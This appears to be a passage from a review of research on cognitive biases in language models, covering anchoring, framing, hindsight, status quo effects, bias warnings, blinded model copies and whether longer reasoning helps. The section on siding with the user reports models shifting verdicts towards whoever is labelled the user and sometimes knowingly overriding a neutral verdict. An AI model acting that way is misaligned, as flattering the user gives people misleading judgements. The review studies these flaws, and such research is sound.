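Each base-rate question described a test for some condition, how common the condition was and how often the test was wrong. If 1 per cent of people have the condition, and the test detects 90 per cent of cases but also gives a positive result for 10 per cent of healthy people, then a person who tests positive has only an 8.33 per cent chance of having it. People tend to neglect the 1 per cent and answer far too high. All six set-ups got these questions almost exactly right, with average errors of at most 0.02 percentage points. But the task is verifiable, since the question supplies every number and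 the model only has to apply a formula.

Qwen3-8B did much worse in a later experiment that put such percentages into short stories. When it gave a single estimate from 0 to 100, it was off by about 37 points on average. The stories may not be the only reason, because the experiments also used different scenarios and answer formats. Even so, near-perfect results on tidy problems don't guarantee good results on the same kind of problem in ordinary prose.

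The conjunction experiment is a modern version of the Linda problem. In one item, Tomasz is 34, spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a field guide, and lists every bird species he sees. The model estimates the probability that he drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club, and in a separate call the probability of the less likely half alone. The score is the first number minus the second, so a positive average points to the fallacy of judging a conjunction more likely than one of its parts. The average is positive for gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-8B, which repeat GPT-3's mistake, but not for the commercial models. A model with a negative average can still commit the fallacy on some items. Jhang cites a study by Imannezhad and colleagues (2026) in which GPT-5 committed it in 18.8 per cent of its judgements and people in 58.5 per cent of theirs.

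In the hindsight experiment, the model estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate call, it was told that the outcome had happened and had to reconstruct the prediction. Jhang reports the shift between the two estimates in two parts, and the figures in the table are their sum. Sonnet 5.5's estimates barely changed, while GPT-6.1 Sol, which had been good at ignoring the random numbers, raised its probabilities by 46 points. It is hard to say how much of this is hindsight bias, because the model may have misread the question as asking what had actually happened, in which case a high probability is a sensible answer. Either way, a user who wants to know whether a past decision was reasonable at the time would get a misleading answer.

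Even the good results do not show whether the models correct themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic do not reveal all the reasoning their models do before answering, and Jhang could not observe it. If a model's estimate shows no effect of the anchor, the anchor may never have influenced the model, or the model may have discounted the number in its hidden reasoning.

### Existing plans and new ones

*AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), a University of Waterloo news release, reports a much larger status quo effect than Jhang found. It describes *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a study published in Environmental Research Communications. The researchers put each of more than 7,500 queries about cars, recipes, home heating and climate policy to at least six of 11 models, for a total of nearly 55,000 prompts. When they asked whether to proceed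 with a plan, the answer was yes 70 per cent of the time if the plan was already in place and 34 per cent if it was new.

Malberg and colleagues found that their models preferred change on average, the opposite of status quo bias. This was one of only two biases in their study with a strongly negative average. Framing effects were also reversed in Kraishan's experiments. Jhang also cites experiments by Horton and colleagues in which models did favour the status quo, and suggests that earlier prompts often failed to separate labelling an option as the current one, preselecting it, and hinting that somebody recommends it.

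Jhang therefore separated them by telling the models that the label or the preselected choice had been assigned at random and that switching cost nothing, and asking them to estimate the probability that an option was the better one for the person concerned. Neither the label nor the preselection moved the average estimate by more than 2 points in any model. For GPT-6.1 Sol, Sonnet 5.5 and both versions of Gemini, the 95 per cent intervals exclude an effect of 5 points or more in either direction. An independent adviser's recommendation, by contrast, moved the estimates by 50 to 72 points.

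When a plan is already in place, somebody usually chose it, perhaps for good reasons, and stopping it may be expensive. Part of the 36-point Waterloo gap could be a reasonable response to this information, and Jhang's results suggest that the effect shrinks a great deal when the current option carries no such information. The comparison is not exact, because models gave a recommendation in one study and a probability in the other.

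The Waterloo results on electric cars are harder to explain this way. The models recommended electric cars more often to users in Norway, where they sell very well, than to users in Canada. In both countries, though, the models recommended electric cars less often than people were already buying them. Their advice lagged behind the status quo, possibly because much of the text they learned from is older than the sales figures.

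### Asking for five estimates at once

Jhang mainly asked whether a different answer format reduces bias within a single pass. The model gives five estimates instead of one, each with a weight for how likely it is to be right, and a program computes the weighted average. For Tomasz the truck driver, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2 per cent when it gave one estimate. When it gave five, it listed 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 5 per cent, and their weighted average was 1.925 per cent. The format resembles the human technique of combining two guesses, but a model writes all five estimates in a single pass, so each can depend on those before it.

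Jhang preregistered the study, publishing the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the main data. Pilot runs left 45 tests worth doing, none of them on Qwen3-8B. Eleven gave a reliable result after allowance for missing answers. Only five of those compared the two formats, while the other six compared ways of wording or arranging the questions when the model gave one estimate. None of the 11 tested anchoring or status quo bias.

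Only one of the five format effects clearly exceeded Jhang's threshold of 5 points, and it was harmful. When gpt-oss-120b had learned that an outcome had happened and then had to give the outcome's probability, a single estimate fell short of 100 per cent by 7 points on average, and the average of five estimates fell short by 18. On the same measure, Sonnet 5.5 improved by 4 points and GPT-6.1 Sol got worse by 1. The other two effects were modest reductions in hindsight shifts, one in Sonnet 5.5 and one in Gemini at high effort.

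The anchoring index appears to change more, falling steeply in Qwen3-8B and rising in gpt-oss-120b, but neither change is good evidence that the format helps or hurts. The interval for the change runs from −1.99 to 0.77 for Qwen3-8B and from −0.79 to 1.10 for gpt-oss-120b, and both include zero by a wide margin.

A preregistered follow-up with four smaller or open models found one reason the format can backfire. On probability problems, the average error was 5.1 points for a single estimate, 7.8 for five estimates without weights and 10.5 for five with weights. Replacing the models' weights with equal weights changed the error by only 0.05 points, so asking for weights evidently made the estimates themselves worse.

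Asking for five weighted estimates instead of one seemed to help on framing questions. The follow-up stated the same facts as success rates or as failure rates. Single estimates differed by an average of 9.2 points between the two wordings, compared with 4.0 points for five weighted estimates. The average error also fell from 7.9 to 2.1, but most of that drop came from one model, Gemma 4 26B.

### Resistance that comes from confidence

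Owusu and Feldman (2026), in *Anchoring Depends on Confidence and Post-Training in Language Models*, found that the more confident a model was, the less an irrelevant number (an anchor) moved its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. They examined Llama and Qwen models, including base models, instruction-tuned models and models trained on the output of other models.

Before a language model writes a number, it assigns a probability to each possible continuation. Confidence here means how concentrated those probabilities are. Suppose that, for the length of a bridge, one model puts 95 per cent of its probability on 90 metres, while another spreads it evenly between 50 and 150. A mention of 135 metres may make numbers near 135 somewhat more likely in both. In the first model, 90 will still be by far the most likely answer, but in the second, a small shift is enough to change the answer.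 The first model's answer would be just as stable if it were wrong and the bridge were really 200 metres long. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* accordingly describes anchoring as a failure of robustness and not simply a lack of knowledge.

On this account, a model that is confident enough in its own answer can resist an anchor without correcting itself or recognising that the number is irrelevant. This may explain much of what Jhang found. In the pilot runs, GPT-6.1 Sol gave the true value in 80 per cent of its estimates without an anchor, Sonnet 5.5 in 70 per cent and Qwen3-8B in 15 per cent. But Owusu and Feldman did not test the commercial models, and a correlation does not prove that making a model more confident would protect it from anchoring.

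If they are right, tests on factual questions understate a model's anchoring bias. A budget, a salary or a risk rating has no recorded true value, so the model's probabilities are likely to be more spread out and an anchor can shift them more. A tester can roughly estimate this spread by sampling the control prompt many times. If nearly all the answers agree, a low anchoring score on that item is weak evidence of how the model will behave when its probabilities are more spread out.

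Owusu and Feldman also found that high anchors had more influence than low ones. A test that uses only low anchors may therefore understate anchoring bias.

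## Telling the model to ignore information, and withholding it

The simplest way to counter biasing information in a prompt is to tell the model to ignore it. Such instructions often weaken a bias but rarely remove it, and in some experiments they made the answers worse. Leaving the information out works better, as long as someone knows what to leave out and the model doesn't need it.

### Hints from an expert

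Lou and Sun put 62 forecasting questions, like the one about Sunday's temperature in Ottawa, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, thirty times each. GPT-4's anchoring index was about 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people. In twelve of the questions, the anchor was an expert's prediction. For these, they tried having the model reason step by step, set out the relevant principles first, ignore the hint, or reflect on its answer. None of these remedies was enough to remove the anchor's influence.

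The result for "ignore the hint" is the easiest to interpret. An expert's guess may deserve some weight, but any shift that remains after the user asks the model to ignore it is a fault.

Lou and Sun had more success when they gave the model two opposing hints. On one question, the average answer was 78 both with the two hints and with none. This works only if the model's unaided answer lies between the hints. On another question, both hints lay on the same side of it, and the two averages were far apart (453,543 and 234,700). A user therefore needs the model's unaided answer to place the hints correctly, and a user who already has that answer doesn't need the hints. Even a well-placed pair may not cancel out, since Owusu and Feldman found that high anchors shift answers more than low ones. Opposing hints make most sense when the biasing number has to stay in the prompt, for instance when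 the model must summarise a report that contains one analyst's forecast.

### Warnings about a named bias

*Addressing cognitive bias in medical language models* (Schmidgall, Harris and colleagues, 2024), an early test of warnings, added a misleading sentence to each of 1,273 questions from the US medical licensing exam. One such sentence said that most of the doctor's colleagues believed a particular wrong answer. There were seven of these sentences, one per bias, each with a matching warning. The warning about colleagues' opinions included "Just because a belief is widely held doesn't mean it's correct." The models had to reply with a single letter, so they couldn't write out any reasoning first.

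The warnings improved accuracy, but unevenly. When the misleading sentence named a wrong answer as the most frequent diagnosis, the warning raised GPT-4's accuracy from 62.7 to 72.0 per cent, close to its 72.7 per cent on the plain questions. When the sentence misrepresented colleagues' opinion, GPT-3.5 improved only from 23.9 to 29.4 per cent, far below its 49.7 per cent on the plain questions. Averaged over the seven biases, accuracy rose from 67.3 to 70.9 per cent for GPT-4 and from 31.1 to 37.9 per cent for GPT-3.5.

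These gains may overstate the reduction in bias, because extra text can also raise accuracy on the plain questions. When Schmidgall and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example of a doctor falling for the bias, its accuracy on the plain questions also rose, from 72.7 to 76.3 per cent. For all six models, the reported accuracy on the plain questions is the same to a tenth of a percentage point with and without the warnings, which suggests that they did not rerun those questions with the warnings added.

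With two worked examples, one of a doctor falling for the bias and one of a doctor resisting it, GPT-4 averaged 74.9 per cent on the misleading questions and 75.7 per cent on the plain ones, so the gap almost closed. But the misleading sentence always recommended a wrong option, as in Lyu and colleagues' questions, so GPT-4 may only have learned from the second example to reject whatever option the sentence recommended. GPT-4 did slightly better with the misleading sentence than without it for two of the seven biases, though differences that small could be chance. The same examples lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 70B, an open model, on the misleading questions.

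### Earlier scores and opening prices

Companies often use language models to grade text, and the prompt may include the grade that an earlier draft received. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In the anchored version, the prompt also described the text as a revision and gave the attempt number and an earlier judge's score. The researchers drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4, so it carried no information about the text. Seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average with this score in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average grade fell by 0.71 points and GPT-4.1's by 0.41.

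Kapetanovic and colleagues then tried warning GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision details. They tested this on a single summary.

| Prompt | Grade without an earlier score | Grade with an earlier score | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 |

The warning made GPT-4.1 grade more generously in both versions, so the gap between them stayed as large as before. A tester who looked only at the anchored grades, which rose from 3.82 to 4.04, would wrongly conclude that the warning had removed about half of the bias. Without the warning, the grade rose by about 0.27 points for each extra point in the earlier score. With it, the size of the earlier score no longer mattered, but the model still marked the text down, perhaps because the prompt presented it as a revised draft that had failed before. The experiment can't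 separate the effect of those details from the effect of the score itself.

The same kind of warning worked much better on another task. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 marketing messages into three categories, and the anchored prompt included a randomly chosen wrong label. Without a warning, the wrong label cut accuracy from 76.3 to 68.5 per cent. With the warning, accuracy was 74.4 per cent whether or not the label was there, although the confidence interval for the change runs about 5 points either way. The label still had some influence that these accuracy figures don't show. With the warning, the model switched to the wrong label in 4.3 per cent of the cases it otherwise got right, compared with 10.2 per cent without the warning. An instruction that greatly reduces a bias in one task can leave it untouched in another, even in the same model.

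Telling a model about a manipulation also does little to protect it. In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) simulated price negotiations in which one copy of a model sold an item to another. They scored the buyer 1 for getting its target price and 0 for paying the most it should accept. When the seller was instructed to open high, a GPT-4o buyer's score fell from −0.04 to −0.41. Telling the buyer about the tactic raised the score only to −0.35. Across four models, telling the buyer recovered between about a sixth and a half of the loss. Some of the remaining loss may reflect ordinary bargaining rather than bias, since the buyer still had to reach a deal with a seller who opened high.

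### Imagining not knowing

Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, made the most detailed comparison between telling a model to ignore information and withholding it. Their experiments concern race, gender and sycophancy (a model's tendency to side with its user), so they bear on anchoring or framing only by analogy. As with anchoring and framing, though, the model has to answer as it would have without a particular piece of information.

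The study used 65 scenarios that each call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan. Yes is always the better outcome for that person. Combining each scenario with two genders and four racial groups produced 520 prompts. Another 65, one per scenario, left out race and gender and used "they". A program filled in templates so that nothing else in a scenario's wording could vary. In the older data set that the study adapted, 91 per cent of the groups of prompts that should have differed only in race also differed in other words. The study tested GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model.

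Christian and Mazor measured the answers in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds of yes. The odds are the probability that the model gave to "yes" as its next word, divided by the probability it gave to "no". At zero logits, yes and no are equally likely, and each additional logit multiplies the odds of yes by about 2.7. If GPT-4.1 is equally likely to say yes or no to a loan when it isn't told the applicant's race and gender, a shift of 3.85 logits towards yes raises its probability of approval from 50 to 98 per cent.

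GPT-4.1's average distance was 3.85 logits when the prompt included race and gender and gave no further instruction. Every attempt to make the model disregard race and gender increased that distance.

| What the model had to do | Distance from the blinded answer, GPT-4.1 | Distance from the blinded answer, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Just answer | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
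| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Say what it would have decided if it didn't know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |
| Consider only a redacted version, with the original still in the conversation | 7.25 | 3.81 |

A large distance does not always mean a different decision. For example, a move from 99 to 99.99 per cent is 4.6 logits, but the applicant gets the loan either way.

The instructions did reduce most of the differences between groups. These differences can shrink while the distance from the blinded answer grows, because a group difference is the gap between two applicants' answers, while the distance is the gap between each of those answers and the blinded one. Suppose that the blinded answer on a loan is 1 logit, and that the model gives 0 to one applicant and 2 to another who differs only in race. The applicants are 2 logits apart, and each is 1 logit from the blinded answer. If an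 instruction changes their answers to 5.5 and 6, the difference between them shrinks to 0.5, but the average distance from the blinded answer grows to 4.75. The model now treats both applicants more leniently than it would have if it had not known their race.

Similarly, both models in the experiment leaned further towards yes when Christian and Mazor told them to ignore race and gender. Asking them to imagine not knowing either pushed answers towards yes mainly in scenarios where the models answered no when that information was withheld. Mentioning race and gender may have made the models reluctant to refuse anybody, but the experiment did not test this. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them.

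Individual decisions could even reverse. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 favoured male applicants by 0.67 logits, but when asked what it would have decided without knowing their gender, it favoured female applicants by 1.95 logits.

Each scenario had only one blinded version, which weakens the comparison because the distances also include any effect of the added wording itself. Asking "What would your decision have been if you didn't know" instead of "please answer yes or no" might shift answers even when race and gender are absent. To isolate the failure to disregard information, a tester would have to put the same instruction in the blinded prompt. The full distance is still the relevant figure for a user who wants the blinded decision, because that user wants to avoid any difference from it, whatever the cause.

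The last row of the table shows that a rewritten question does not help much while the original is still in the context. The user asked the model to rewrite the scenario without race and gender, and Christian and Mazor supplied a correct rewrite as the model's reply. The user then asked the model to forget the original and judge only the new text. Differences between groups were no longer statistically significant, but the answers were much further from the blinded ones than when the model answered the original question directly. GPT-4.1 had become too lenient and Qwen too strict.

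Models also fail to set aside knowledge from their training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, asked nine models to forecast events using only what they could have known before January 2023. The models had probably seen the outcomes of about 200 questions in training, and could not have seen those of 276 others. If the instruction worked, the forecasts should have been equally good on both sets, but it closed only 48 per cent of the gap. Easier questions do not fully explain the difference. On the same questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data covered the period, had a lower average squared error (0.136) than GPT-5.1 (0.204), whose data did not. The models trained to reason at length had the larger gap, even though 98.8 per cent of their reasoning texts contained no facts they had been told not to use.

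### The blinded copy

People cannot forget a candidate's gender on request, but they can give a colleague the file with the gender removed. A language model can give the file to a blinded copy of itself, which is a fresh call to the same model with a prompt that never contained the biasing information. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool for making such calls and told them that it would run a prompt on a new instance with no memory of the conversation.

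The models hardly ever called a copy unprompted. When the scenario included race and gender but no instruction about them, Qwen did so in 0 per cent of cases and GPT-4.1 in 3 per cent. An instruction not to discriminate made little difference (1 and 0 per cent). When Christian and Mazor told the models to ignore race and gender, the rates rose to 30 per cent for Qwen and 24 per cent for GPT-4.1. When they asked what the models would have decided without knowing race and gender, the rates were 8 and 35 per cent. Even when asked directly for the blinded decision, then, the models usually guessed it instead of calling a copy.

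GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender outright, but when it was told to ignore them, a third of its calls revealed the gender through a pronoun, as did 78 per cent of Qwen's. Some calls left out the question, even though the copy could not see the rest of the conversation.

To test how the models would use a properly blinded answer, Christian and Mazor wrote the redacted prompts themselves and presented the copy's "yes" or "no" as if the model had made the call. Both models mostly adopted that answer. With any of the three instructions, their answers were closer to the blinded ones than when they answered directly, and they no longer showed a significant preference for any group. Without an instruction, they still deferred to the copy's answer, but less.

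### Siding with the user

The sycophancy experiments used 240 prompts based on 60 disputes, such as one between roommates who disagree about when to wash the dishes. Every prompt contained both parties' accounts in full. The four prompts for each dispute differed only in the order of the accounts and in which one was labeled as the user's. A neutral judge would ignore the label. On average, labeling a position as the user's raised Qwen's support for it by 16.10 logits and GPT-4.1's by 9.34.

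Instructions again had little effect on Qwen, whose shift stayed above 11 logits whatever the wording. Asking GPT-4.1 to ignore which party was the user, or to answer as if it didn't know, reduced the shift but left it at 2.5 logits or more. Telling it not to be sycophantic overcorrected, producing a shift of 5.94 logits against the user, which is no better than flattery when the user is right.

For the blinded copy, Christian and Mazor replaced "my side" and "their side" with randomly chosen letters. Shown the copy's verdict, GPT-4.1 followed it in 79 per cent of cases and Qwen in 85 per cent, and sycophancy fell well below the level that any instruction had achieved on average. It did not vanish, because both models overruled the copy more readily when it had decided against the user. GPT-4.1 accepted 83 per cent of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76 per cent of those that did not.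 For Qwen, the figures were 94 and 89 per cent. (Both are higher than Qwen's overall rate of 85 per cent, so the three numbers can't all cover the same cases.)

Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, since they had seen the neutral verdict and still gave the answer that favored the user. That may be too strong, because a model that is biased towards the user when it reads the dispute could find the neutral verdict unconvincing without intending to flatter. Still, the procedure leaves a readable record each time a model overrides the neutral verdict, which an ordinary answer does not.

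The overrides also suggest a simpler design, in which a program that already has a properly redacted prompt returns the copy's answer as the final one. Showing that answer to a model whose prompt identifies the user requires another call and can reintroduce the bias.

### Whether newer models keep to the boundary

Both of Christian and Mazor's models are old, and the best evidence on newer ones comes from role-play. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models speak as characters who could not know everything in the prompt. In one scene, a character who doesn't know Spanish overhears two mechanics mention in Spanish where a mirror is hidden, and a companion then asks the character what the men were talking about. Each scene had a second version with a different hidden fact, so Zhang could subtract lucky guesses. Across eleven open models, characters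 revealed facts they could not have understood 67 percentage points more often than guessing would explain, and facts they could not have heard 72 points more often. When asked separately, most of these models could correctly say what the character had understood or heard.

The leading commercial models did much better. GPT-6 Sol almost never leaked anything, and Claude Opus 5.5 leaked at most 5 points above guessing. Claude Sonnet 5.5's leak rate for speech in an unknown language was 26 points with little reasoning and 3 with a lot. But these results depended on the prompt's format. When Zhang changed the layout and wording of scenes in which Gemini 3.1 Pro had leaked nothing, its rate rose to 21 points. Giving the models only what the character could observe stopped the leaks, and the character could still report what it knew.

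Keeping a secret is probably easier for a model than resisting an anchor. To play the role, the model only has to avoid mentioning the mirror. But an anchor may shift the model's estimate even if the model never mentions it, just as outcomes that the reasoning never mentioned improved the forecasts in Li and colleagues' experiment.

### What blinding cannot do

Withholding biasing information requires knowing what to remove. This is easy when the information has its own place in the prompt, like the earlier score in a grading system, and Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving such details out where the workflow allows. It is harder in ordinary prose, where a pronoun or a name can reveal what the redaction was meant to hide. Christian and Mazor could remove race and gender cleanly because they had written the templates. A model that has to remove the information itself must first suspect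 a bias, and the call rates of 0 and 3 per cent suggest that it rarely will.

Some information cannot be withheld. The buyer in a negotiation needs to hear the seller's price. A surgeon's record has to appear as a success rate or a failure rate, and removing both would remove the facts. A blinded copy of the model also keeps any biases it acquired in training and is still exposed to the rest of the prompt, including the order in which the parties to a dispute appear.

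The removed fact may also be relevant. An earlier score from a competent judge is some evidence about a text, and Kapetanovic and colleagues cite research in which such scores helped human raters calibrate their own. Christian and Mazor left age out of their experiments partly for this reason. In one of the original scenarios, the question is whether the armed forces should accept a recruit, and US law limits the age of enlistment. A copy that does not know the applicant's age would treat a 20-year-old and a 100-year-old alike.

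## Longer reasoning before the answer

A model that writes out its reasoning could correct itself within a single pass, for example by identifying an anchoring number as irrelevant to the question and answering without it. Experimental results differ on how often this happens. Longer reasoning seems to help when the question requires working something out or sticking to a target, but so far there is little sign that it helps with open judgements, such as how large a budget should be.

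### How much the models really reasoned

In October 2026, Kraishan ran the most direct test, using 30 management scenarios from Malberg and colleagues' collection. Five scenarios covered each of six biases: anchoring, framing, loss aversion, availability, confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes) and escalation of commitment (carrying on with a failing plan because of what one has already put into it). Seven models from four developers answered both versions of every scenario ten times at each setting, for a total of 12,350 calls, including an extra condition for anchoring.

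Kraishan compared each reasoning model with a counterpart that answers without reasoning tokens. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with reasoning switched off. Reasoning can't be switched off in DeepSeek-R1 or the reasoning version of Qwen3, so their counterparts were DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-Instruct, which also differ from them in training.

The reasoning models ran with limits of up to 8,192 reasoning tokens, but they could use fewer. Kraishan recorded how many tokens each call used, and the averages show that the limits had much less effect than a user might expect.

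| Ceiling | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen3, reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,188 | 1,074 |
| 1,024 | 437 | 116 | 1,555 | 1,321 |
| 4,096 | 575 | 118 | 1,605 | 1,440 |
| 8,192 | 620 | 118 | 1,617 | 1,436 |

Claude stayed within the ceilings but never came close to the larger ones. The service that passed on the calls converted GPT-5.1's ceilings into effort levels, and the model produced the same short paragraph of reasoning at all three. Raising the ceiling eightfold, from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens, therefore added only 183 tokens of reasoning for Claude and two for GPT-5.1, so reporting the ceilings alone would have overstated the increase. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 reasoned even with a ceiling of zero (Kraishan left those answers out of the analysis), and they exceeded the 1,024-token ceiling in 79 and 52 per cent of their calls, respectively.

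### Reasoning and the size of the bias

The reasoning model was not less biased in any of the four families. The average magnitude of the bias score was 0.299 with reasoning and 0.243 without it for GPT-5.1, 0.275 and 0.249 for DeepSeek, and 0.301 and 0.287 for Qwen. The reasoning models scored 0.031 higher on average across all four families, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .157; 95 per cent interval −0.010 to +0.074). Any benefit on these items is probably small, since the largest reduction in the interval is 0.010 and a typical shift was about a quarter of the scale.

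Bias also did not reliably fall as the models used more tokens. In Claude, the magnitude of the bias rose by about 0.003 with each doubling of tokens, or 0.03 between no reasoning and 620 tokens, which could also be chance. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 showed no reliable trend. GPT-5.1 became more biased with reasoning in one of Kraishan's two analyses, but its token counts varied so little that this is effectively another comparison of reasoning on and off.

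The averages hide large differences between the biases. A positive score in the next table is a shift in the human direction.

| Bias | Mean score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | +0.163 | +0.111 to +0.215 |
| Availability | −0.035 | −0.068 to +0.005 |
| Escalation of commitment | −0.070 | −0.119 to −0.031 |
| Confirmation bias | −0.139 | −0.249 to −0.043 |
| Framing | −0.336 | −0.403 to −0.245 |
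| Loss aversion | −0.586 | −0.914 to +0.031 |

After correction for six tests, only the anchoring (p = .037) and framing (p = .010) effects differed reliably from zero. Every model showed anchoring, from 0.11 in the reasoning version of Qwen3 to 0.20 in Claude without reasoning. Framing moved answers by a third of the scale, but in the opposite direction from people, so a test for only the human pattern would have found no framing bias.

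Kraishan suggests that developers have trained models to give "rational" answers and pushed them past neutral. A model that simply maximised expected value, for example, would show the reversed loss aversion. But if so, the two versions of those items must differ in expected value, and a shift between them is reasonable, not a bias. This would also complicate the main result, because loss aversion has the largest scores of the six biases and so strongly affects the average magnitude. A model that used its reasoning to calculate expected values more carefully would look more biased. Kraishan found no trend with tokens within any single bias either, though with five items per bias only a large trend would have been visible.

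All seven models showed four biases in the opposite direction from humans. The choice of items alone could produce this agreement, although Kraishan argues that it would not. All seven models answered the same five items for each bias, so an oddity in one item could push every model the same way.

### Restating the anchor

For the anchoring scenarios, Kraishan also tried a one-line instruction to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five items, by 0.004 to 0.036. The average reduction was 0.015, about a tenth of the original effect, and with only five items it was not quite statistically significant (p = .057). Five of the seven models improved, while DeepSeek-V3 got worse.

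Kraishan added the instruction only to the treatment prompts, so some of that 0.015 may be unrelated to anchoring. Kraishan contrasts the instruction with extra reasoning, which did not lower anchoring, but the study never tested the two against each other. Five items may also be too few to detect an equally small benefit from reasoning. The instruction is worth trying because it takes almost no effort to add.

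### Results in favour of reasoning

Huang and colleagues reached a more hopeful conclusion with SynAnchors, a set of 100 anchoring questions. Forty of these put an irrelevant number before the question, as in the pelican example. In the other sixty, the model first says whether, for instance, the number of fjords in Norway is higher or lower than 2,500, and then estimates the number. Huang and colleagues counted such a question as affected if the answers after high and low anchors differed reliably and the anchoring index was above 0.4.

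The two reasoning models had the lowest shares of affected questions among the eleven models, at 22 per cent for a large Qwen3 model and 25 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. GPT-4o followed at 27.3 per cent, and the rest ranged from 34.7 to 60.5 per cent. The gap between DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o is about two questions, and on irrelevant numbers alone DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse than GPT-4o (15 against 12.8 per cent). Huang and colleagues did not test either reasoning model without its reasoning. Most of the models with higher shares were also far smaller, so size may explain much of the difference.

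They also tried to induce reasoning in two small models that normally answer immediately. Asking the models to think carefully did not help, and the share of affected questions rose slightly, from 34.7 to 36.8 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 40 to 43 per cent in Qwen2.5-7B. However, they also instructed the models to answer concisely and avoid full sentences, which left hardly any room to reason in writing.

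A more specific procedure, Anti-DP (for "anti-dual-process"), worked better on some questions. It tells the model to consider how it would judge the matter without a reference value, set its own criteria, and reason from them in up to 128 tokens. Another prompt then asks for a final answer, so the procedure takes more than one pass.

| Share of questions affected | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama with Anti-DP | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen with Anti-DP |
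|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 38.3% | 19.0% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| Irrelevant numbers | 29.0% | 33.3% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| All questions | 34.7% | 24.7% | 40.0% | 40.8% |

All the gains are on the two-step questions, where the model has just compared its estimate with the anchor. The share rose in both models on irrelevant numbers. Anti-DP used about as many reasoning tokens as GPT-5.1 did in Kraishan's study, so its success on the two-step questions probably depends more on what the model had to reason about than on the length of the reasoning.

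Takenami and colleagues tested reasoning in the price negotiations where the seller opens high. They kept the same seller and used a reasoning model as the buyer, either OpenAI's o1 at its highest reasoning effort or the open model QwQ-32B. The buyer scores 1 if it pays its target price and 0 if it pays its limit. The next table shows how far this score fell from its level in ordinary negotiations.

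| Buyer | Fall when the seller opens high | Fall when the buyer also knows the tactic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.26 | 0.00 |

Without a warning, o1 lost as much as GPT-4o. QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5, the model it was built from, and with a warning it lost nothing. Takenami and colleagues conclude that extended deliberation reduces anchoring. The o1 result supports only the narrower claim that reasoning helps a model act on a warning. The QwQ result is better evidence for their conclusion, although QwQ differs from Qwen2.5 in its training as well as in how long it reasons.

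Some of the benefit may also come from ordinary bargaining skill. In one negotiation over an apartment, the seller wanted $2,550 but opened at $2,850, and the buyer, who knew about the tactic, wanted to pay $1,530. As the buyer, GPT-4o settled at $2,400, while o1 kept pressing towards its own target and got $1,950. But o1 was the better negotiator even when the seller had no instruction to open high, with an average score of 0.21 against −0.04 for GPT-4o.

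Knipper and colleagues found that reasoning models resisted framing better than other models of similar size. QwQ-32B gave biased answers to 18 per cent of the framing questions, compared with 40 per cent for Qwen2.5-32B. They report no comparable gain on other biases, but their figures show QwQ doing better than Qwen2.5 on all eight biases tested, with a gap on representativeness almost as large as the one on framing (41 per cent against 60). The advantage on framing was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model retrained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which gave biased answers to 28 per cent of the questions, compared with 30 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B.

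### Where in the network anchoring arises

Huang and colleagues think reasoning helps because anchoring is "shallow", meaning that it arises in the early layers of the network. They examined Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, on ten questions where it had shown anchoring, using a technique called activation patching. The technique needs three runs of the model:

1. In the clean run, the model reads the normal question, and the researchers save its internal activations at every layer.
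2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representations of key words, including the anchor, which changes its prediction.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but copy one saved activation back into place.

If the prediction moves back towards the clean one, the restored activation carried information that mattered. Huang and colleagues measure the recovery with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

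recovery = *D*(clean, corrupted) − *D*(clean, restored)

On the two-step questions, restoring the anchor and the words "higher" and "lower" had a clear effect only in the layers before the middle ones. Huang and colleagues infer that other information can weaken the anchor's influence, and that reasoning supplies such information.

*Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* traced the connections that carry the anchor's influence in four models, using 100 multiple-choice questions. These connections lay mostly in the earlier layers of the two Llama models, but in the middle and later layers of the two Qwen models. Even an anchor that acts in early layers would not be easy to dilute with longer reasoning. The model uses all its layers to produce each token, and the anchor stays in the prompt, so it can influence every new token.

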